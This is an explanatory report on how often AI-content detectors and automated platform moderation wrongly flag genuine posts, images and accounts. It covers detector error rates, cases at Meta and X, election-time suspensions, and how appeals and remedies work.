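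Results from one study are much closer to independence than to this extreme. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran two commercial detectors on applications to an American master's programme, each of which included five essays. Nearly all applicants in 2022 must have written their own essays, because ChatGPT came out only one day before that year's deadline. The detector Pangram marked 2.8% of the 2022 essays as at least partly AI-written, and 11.9% of applicants had at least one such essay. If its errors were fully independent, 13.2% of applicants would have had one.

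Photographs may be different, because people usually use the same phone and editing app. *Deepfakes* (2025), a position paper on what counts as a "real" image, reports that unprocessed photographs from two recent iPhone models sharply lowered the accuracy of most detectors. The owner of such a phone could face the same error repeatedly.

### Detectors of AI text

The best text detectors now very rarely flag human writing. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written research abstracts, or 0.02%. The true rate could be as high as 0.11%, still far below the 1% in the examples above. In the admissions study, GPTZero's strictest setting wrongly flagged 0.1% to 0.3% of essays each year.

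General-purpose language models can also detect machine-generated text. According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), they wrongly flagged almost none of 9,687 human-written English documents. One of them, Sol, cost $27 per 1,000 documents, compared with $376 for Pangram. Pangram charges 5 cents per 100 words, so the documents must have averaged about 750 words, far longer than most social media posts.

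Because of this caution, Pangram missed 27% to 45% of the abstracts that AI had rewritten, depending on the field, and about four in five of those rewritten by one model, Muse-Glimmer.

Evidence on short posts is more limited. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero made no errors on 200 human-written texts, including 50 Reddit posts. This is encouraging, but with only 50 posts tested, the true error rate for such posts could still be as high as about 6%.

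Free detectors differ widely in how often they flag human writing. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 of them on academic manuscripts written by non-native English speakers between 2018 and 2022. Binoculars flagged almost none, Fast-DetectGPT flagged 25%, and four older tools that measure how predictable the wording is flagged practically all of them. The researchers used each tool's standard settings, which may not suit academic prose. Even so, when someone checks a stranger's post, the result could depend heavily on which free tool they use.

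Errors are harder to define when a person writes a text and AI polishes it. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) reports that Pangram flagged 64 to 80% of human-written abstracts after light AI editing, and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49%. Neither flagged any of the unedited abstracts from 2013 to 2015. The label "AI-assisted" would be accurate for the edited abstracts, but "AI-generated" would be unfair to the person who did the research and wrote the first draft. The detectors caught fewer than 4% of fully AI-written versions that had been disguised with "humanizer" software. Someone who asks a chatbot to fix their grammar can therefore be much more likely to be flagged than someone who tries to hide AI use.

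### Detectors of AI images

Image detectors are much less reliable, and their errors matter more for AI labels because platforms' labelling rules mainly cover images, video and audio. Each of the six systems that Chrysidis and colleagues tested wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of genuine images. Those rates stayed fairly steady from 2023 to 2025, while the systems caught fewer AI images. RINE, for example, caught 75% in early 2023 and 39% in late 2025. If the proportion of AI images stayed the same, the share of its flags that were correct must have fallen too.

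von Stryk and Keuper (2026), in *LAION-Mobile*, tested twelve detectors, eleven of them published methods and one a variant of their own, on a set of 9,115 ordinary smartphone photographs. The results depended heavily on the threshold, the score above which a detector calls an image AI-made. When the researchers set it using images from older generators, the detector UnivFD wrongly flagged only 0.2% of the photographs. When they set it using recent AI images, UnivFD flagged 39%. With this second threshold, the twelve detectors flagged between 17% and 91%.

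These figures are so high partly because the researchers set the threshold where a detector makes errors on the same share of real and AI images, and most of the twelve detectors could barely tell recent AI images from real ones. A platform could protect photographers better with a stricter threshold, but it would then miss most of the fakes. In a separate test with recent AI images, no detector caught more than 13.5% of them at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the real images.

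Platforms may have better detectors than these, but they don't release the error rates needed to check. Newer phones may also make detection harder. Hardly any of the test photographs came from a phone released since 2021. *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026) describes phone cameras that now use generative AI to add invented detail to zoomed and night-time shots. A photograph of a distant road sign may therefore contain letters that the camera made up, and a detector that flags the picture for those letters would be casting doubt on a real scene.

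The way people share pictures can also cause errors. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that a combination of five detectors misjudged 106 of 2,000 images, including 66 real images that it classified as AI-made. The misjudged images were more compressed, at about 0.26 bytes per pixel compared with 0.36 for the rest. Compression removes the fine traces that some detectors rely on. Eyewitness pictures often pass through several apps and screenshots before they reach a public feed, so detectors may be especially likely to misjudge them.

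### Who is wrongly flagged most

In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven text detectors on essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English exam. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) recounts that the detectors wrongly flagged a large share of these essays as AI-generated but rarely flagged essays by native speakers. Many detectors at that time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use simpler vocabulary.

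The better detectors have changed, but people still cite the higher error rate for non-native English writers as if it applied to all of them. Isley and colleagues found no higher error rate for international applicants, or for those who had taken an English language test. Turnitin, which sells a detector to universities, reported a gap in its own tests only for texts under 300 words. This matters for social media, where most posts are shorter.

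Park and colleagues found that some free tools still perform very badly on non-native writing, but they couldn't measure how much of this is bias because their study included no manuscripts by native speakers. Having a native speaker edit the manuscripts lowered the share that one detector, MAGE, flagged from 17% to 8% but raised the share that another, Fast-DetectGPT, flagged from 25% to 32%, which suggests that non-native style isn't the whole problem. One of the researchers works for the editing company that supplied the manuscripts.

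Autistic writers have also reported false accusations. In *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, Chambers and Kelley (2026) ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums, a statistically significant but small gap. In both groups, it was more likely to flag shorter posts. The detector is very old, and some of the posts may really have been AI-generated.

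### Real pictures with an AI label

Meta's first AI labels were sometimes misleading even when the signals behind them were correct. From May 2024, Meta put the words "Made with AI" on images whose files contained standard signals of AI use. Photographers soon found the label on pictures they had taken with a camera and only retouched. The news site TechCrunch reported that Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, was among them. Editing software had written the signal into the file after a minor change. In July 2024, Meta changed the wording to "AI info", and that September it moved the label into the post's menu for images that AI had only edited.

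A mistaken AI label loses a wedding photographer some trust and engagement, but it does more damage to evidence of a real event, because viewers tend to believe the label. In October 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that a free detector had classified as AI-generated a photograph of a burned body that Israel's government published after the Hamas attack. People on X used the result to dismiss the picture as fake, although a forensic expert found no sign that AI had made it.

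A Community Note can do similar damage even if X never shows it, as happened with screenshots of the false note about MSNBC's protest footage.

### Genuine accounts suspended

Wrongful suspensions come mostly from systems that look for suspicious behaviour, which platforms also use to find spam networks. These suspensions are often unrelated to AI-made content.

In March 2026, users complained that X was suspending accounts for "inauthentic behaviors" when they had done little more than like posts and scroll. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, said that a bug in a new spam filter had wrongly flagged a subset of accounts for about 12 hours, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). He said that X had reinstated 99% of the affected accounts. X did not say how many accounts were affected, so the size of the remaining 1% is unknown.

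The bug can't explain every complaint. One user said X had suspended their 249,000-follower account more than four months earlier. Others said X had rejected their appeals within seconds or told them it had restored an account they still couldn't use.

Meta has had similar problems. Camille Hanson and her husband taught English to nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged their accounts for deletion, saying she had broken its rules on fraud. A week later, it rejected her appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) also describes how Athenia Rodney lost the accounts of a Juneteenth organisation she had run for 17 years. Meta had accused her of sharing child exploitation material, but hackers had taken over her accounts. Meta did nothing until the *New York Times* intervened.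 More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

Meta replied that its older tools had banned the five accounts the newspaper had raised, and that its new AI tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. The 13% is hard to judge without knowing how many mistakes the staff made. If staff were wrong in 10 of every 100 cases, the new tools would be wrong in about 9.

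### Errors during elections

Some mistaken suspensions matter because of when they happen. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the No Kings coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, during a national day of action to encourage early voting. The account was offline for about 90 minutes, and the organisers couldn't post again until after 5 p.m.

Meta apologised and said that very frequent posting can trigger its automated systems. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours. Meta then said instead that its security systems had detected a tool built on Anthropic's AI model Claude reading profiles, posts and hashtags in intense bursts, at about four times the earlier rate. Legum (2026), in *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*, lists other critics of Trump whose accounts Meta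 had restricted by mistake, and notes that Meta did not answer when asked whether the administration had contacted it about No Kings. A list of only Trump's critics can't show bias, because it leaves out mistakes that affected other people. Meta has not published the data that could settle whether there was bias.

Ten days later, Meta suspended an Instagram page that Angie Nixon, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Florida, used to reach Latino voters. Her campaign was posting from a rally a week before the election. In its notice, Meta said the account broke its rules on "account integrity" and gave her until 25 April 2027 to appeal, according to Carbonaro (2026), in *Democratic candidate says Meta suspended campaign page during key rally*. The page was back by the next morning, but a decision on an appeal could have come almost six months after the vote.

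In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court that Meta was limiting his reach before the October run-off. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*, reports that Meta blamed technical errors and denied favouring his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro. Bolsonaro's campaign later said that Meta had treated it unfairly too. The court ordered Meta to treat both candidates equally or pay 500,000 reais (about $98,000) a day. Prosecutors argued that the errors varied by candidate, which would count against a purely technical explanation. Lula won, and the court has yet to decide whether to fine Meta.

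### Meta's figures on its own mistakes

Meta is unusual in publishing an estimate of its precision, the share of its removals that were correct. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put this at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so roughly one in ten removals was a mistake. By the end of June 2026, the figures were about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

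Meta prefers to emphasise that it wrongly removes less than 0.1% of everything people post. Both figures are correct. The 0.1% is the chance that an average post is wrongly removed, while one in ten is the chance that a given removal was a mistake. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, reports that Meta counted more than 36.5 million mistakes on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram in the third quarter of 2025, or over 570,000 a day across the two platforms.

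The method leaves out several things that matter to a wrongly penalised author:

- **Accounts.** Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines the measure as the share of removed content that really broke the rules. It gives no equivalent figure for suspended accounts.
- **Outside judgement.** Meta's reviewers check a sample of removals against Meta's own policies. If a policy is unfair, removing a post under it still counts as correct.
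- **Coverage.** The measure covers "the majority" of enforcement actions, and Meta doesn't list the rest.
- **Differences between rules.** Meta acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter on Facebook, but on fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Spam therefore dominates the average.

Combining all types of violation in one precision figure could hide serious problems. Suppose Meta removed 300 million posts as spam with 92% precision and 5 million as violent with 50% precision. The overall precision would still be 91%, although half of the posts removed as violent would have been removed by mistake. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that the company calculates precision separately for each type of violation to estimate its total mistakes, but the headline figures combine them.

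Averages can also hide short failures. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that a bug more than doubled the number of mistaken removals for "a very brief period" in late 2025. During that period, users faced a much higher risk of mistaken removal than the quarterly figure suggests.

### Reasons and appeals

An author can't challenge a decision without knowing the reason for it. The EU requires platforms to give a statement of reasons for removals, demotions and account closures, but the statement is only useful if it identifies what triggered the decision. "Account integrity" was too vague a reason for Nixon's campaign to answer. If Meta had told the No Kings organisers about the Claude tool, they could have switched it off or explained it. Platforms have some reason to be vague, because spammers can also use a detailed explanation to learn what to avoid.

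Under Article 20 of the Digital Services Act, users have at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge, and the platform can't decide these complaints by automated means alone. Article 21 lets them take the dispute to an independent certified body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but the decision doesn't bind it. These rights cover removal, demotion, lost earnings and suspension. An AI label alone doesn't clearly fall under any of these, so a photographer whose work is mislabelled may have no legal right of appeal.

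Appeals succeed quite often. The European Commission has reported that large platforms reversed about 30% of the decisions that EU users challenged through internal complaints. In the first half of 2025, independent bodies overturned the platforms' decisions in about half of the cases they closed about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

Neither figure is an error rate, because people who know they are innocent are more likely to appeal. Suppose a platform penalises 10,000 posts, 900 of them by mistake. If half of the wrongly penalised authors appeal and 5% of the others do, the platform receives 905 appeals. A perfect reviewer would reverse 450 of them, or about 50%, although only 9% of the original decisions were wrong. The other 450 mistakes would stand because their authors did not appeal.

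A low reversal rate is just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the first decisions were good or that the appeals were reviewed carelessly.

### Appeals decided by software

By June 2026, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of Meta's review requests, according to a *Financial Times* report that Wallace cites. Meta aims to automate at least 90% of requests for some types of violation by the end of the year. It had promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that "people will remain at the center of our approach", mainly by writing policies and designing and checking the AI systems.

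An automated appeal can work well if the second check makes different mistakes from the first. In the opening example, a detector made 4,500 correct flags and 9,950 wrong ones. An independent second check with the same accuracy would confirm 4,050 of the correct flags and only about 100 of the wrong ones, raising precision from 31% to 98%. A second check that relied on the same features as the first would confirm nearly all the wrong flags.

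A person doing a second check could see within a minute that No Kings is a real protest movement, but would find it much harder to tell AI writing from human writing. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to judge 100 essays. Given one essay that GPTZero had classed as AI-written and one it had classed as human, the officers would have found the first more suspicious only about 70% of the time. Photographers and writers who are falsely accused would do better to show evidence that the detector never saw, such as the camera's original file or earlier drafts.

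In its first case on account bans, in 2026, the Oversight Board upheld Meta's decision to disable the account but criticised how Meta handles bans in general. The case drew more than 750 public comments, according to the Oversight Board's *Board Upholds Ban in First Accounts Case*. Many came from people who never received an explanation, could not appeal, or could not download their content, as MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* reports. The Board called for an appeals process that lets users explain themselves in writing. It also found that Meta's two systems for disabling accounts lacked transparency and consistency, and described one of them as "one and done" (Oversight Board's *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed*).

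### Matching the remedy to the penalty

The right remedy depends on how much the author stands to lose and how quickly.

| Mistaken action | What the author loses | Suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AI label | Some trust and engagement | The creator removes the label, and the platform checks a sample |
| Reduced reach or removal | Most of the post's audience, often within a day | A specific reason and an independent check within hours |
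| Suspension or ban | Followers, income and old posts | Human review before the ban, then an appeal to a different person and an outside body |

When correcting a mistaken label, speed and low cost matter more than certainty. YouTube lets creators remove many automatic labels themselves, which corrects a mistake in seconds without a reviewer. Deceivers can use this option too, so the platform should check some of these removals, starting with fast-spreading, realistic videos of emergencies. If it finds that a creator lied, it can restore the label and stop the creator from removing it again.

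Letting users reverse penalties themselves would be too generous for a suspended spam network, because its owner would reverse every suspension. A 90-day dispute procedure would be pointless for a mislabelled photographer, because most of the people who will ever see the picture see it within a few days, with the wrong label.

Reduced reach and removal fall in between. A platform could recover some of a wrongly demoted post's lost audience by recommending it again as if it were new, but that would do little for a post announcing a rally that has already ended.

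Meta promised Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. A deadline like this suits accounts that matter most on particular days, but it applied only to the presidential campaigns. A Senate candidate or an organisation like No Kings would have had no such guarantee.

Checking before a ban is better than relying on an appeal afterwards. A platform that blocks millions of new spam accounts can't have a person look at each one, and someone who loses an hour-old account can open another. But a platform could require a human decision before it closes any account with several years of history or a large following, unless the account poses an immediate danger. Hackers often take over such accounts, as they did Rodney's. The platform should then lock the account and help the owner recover it,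 because a ban punishes the victim for what the hackers posted.
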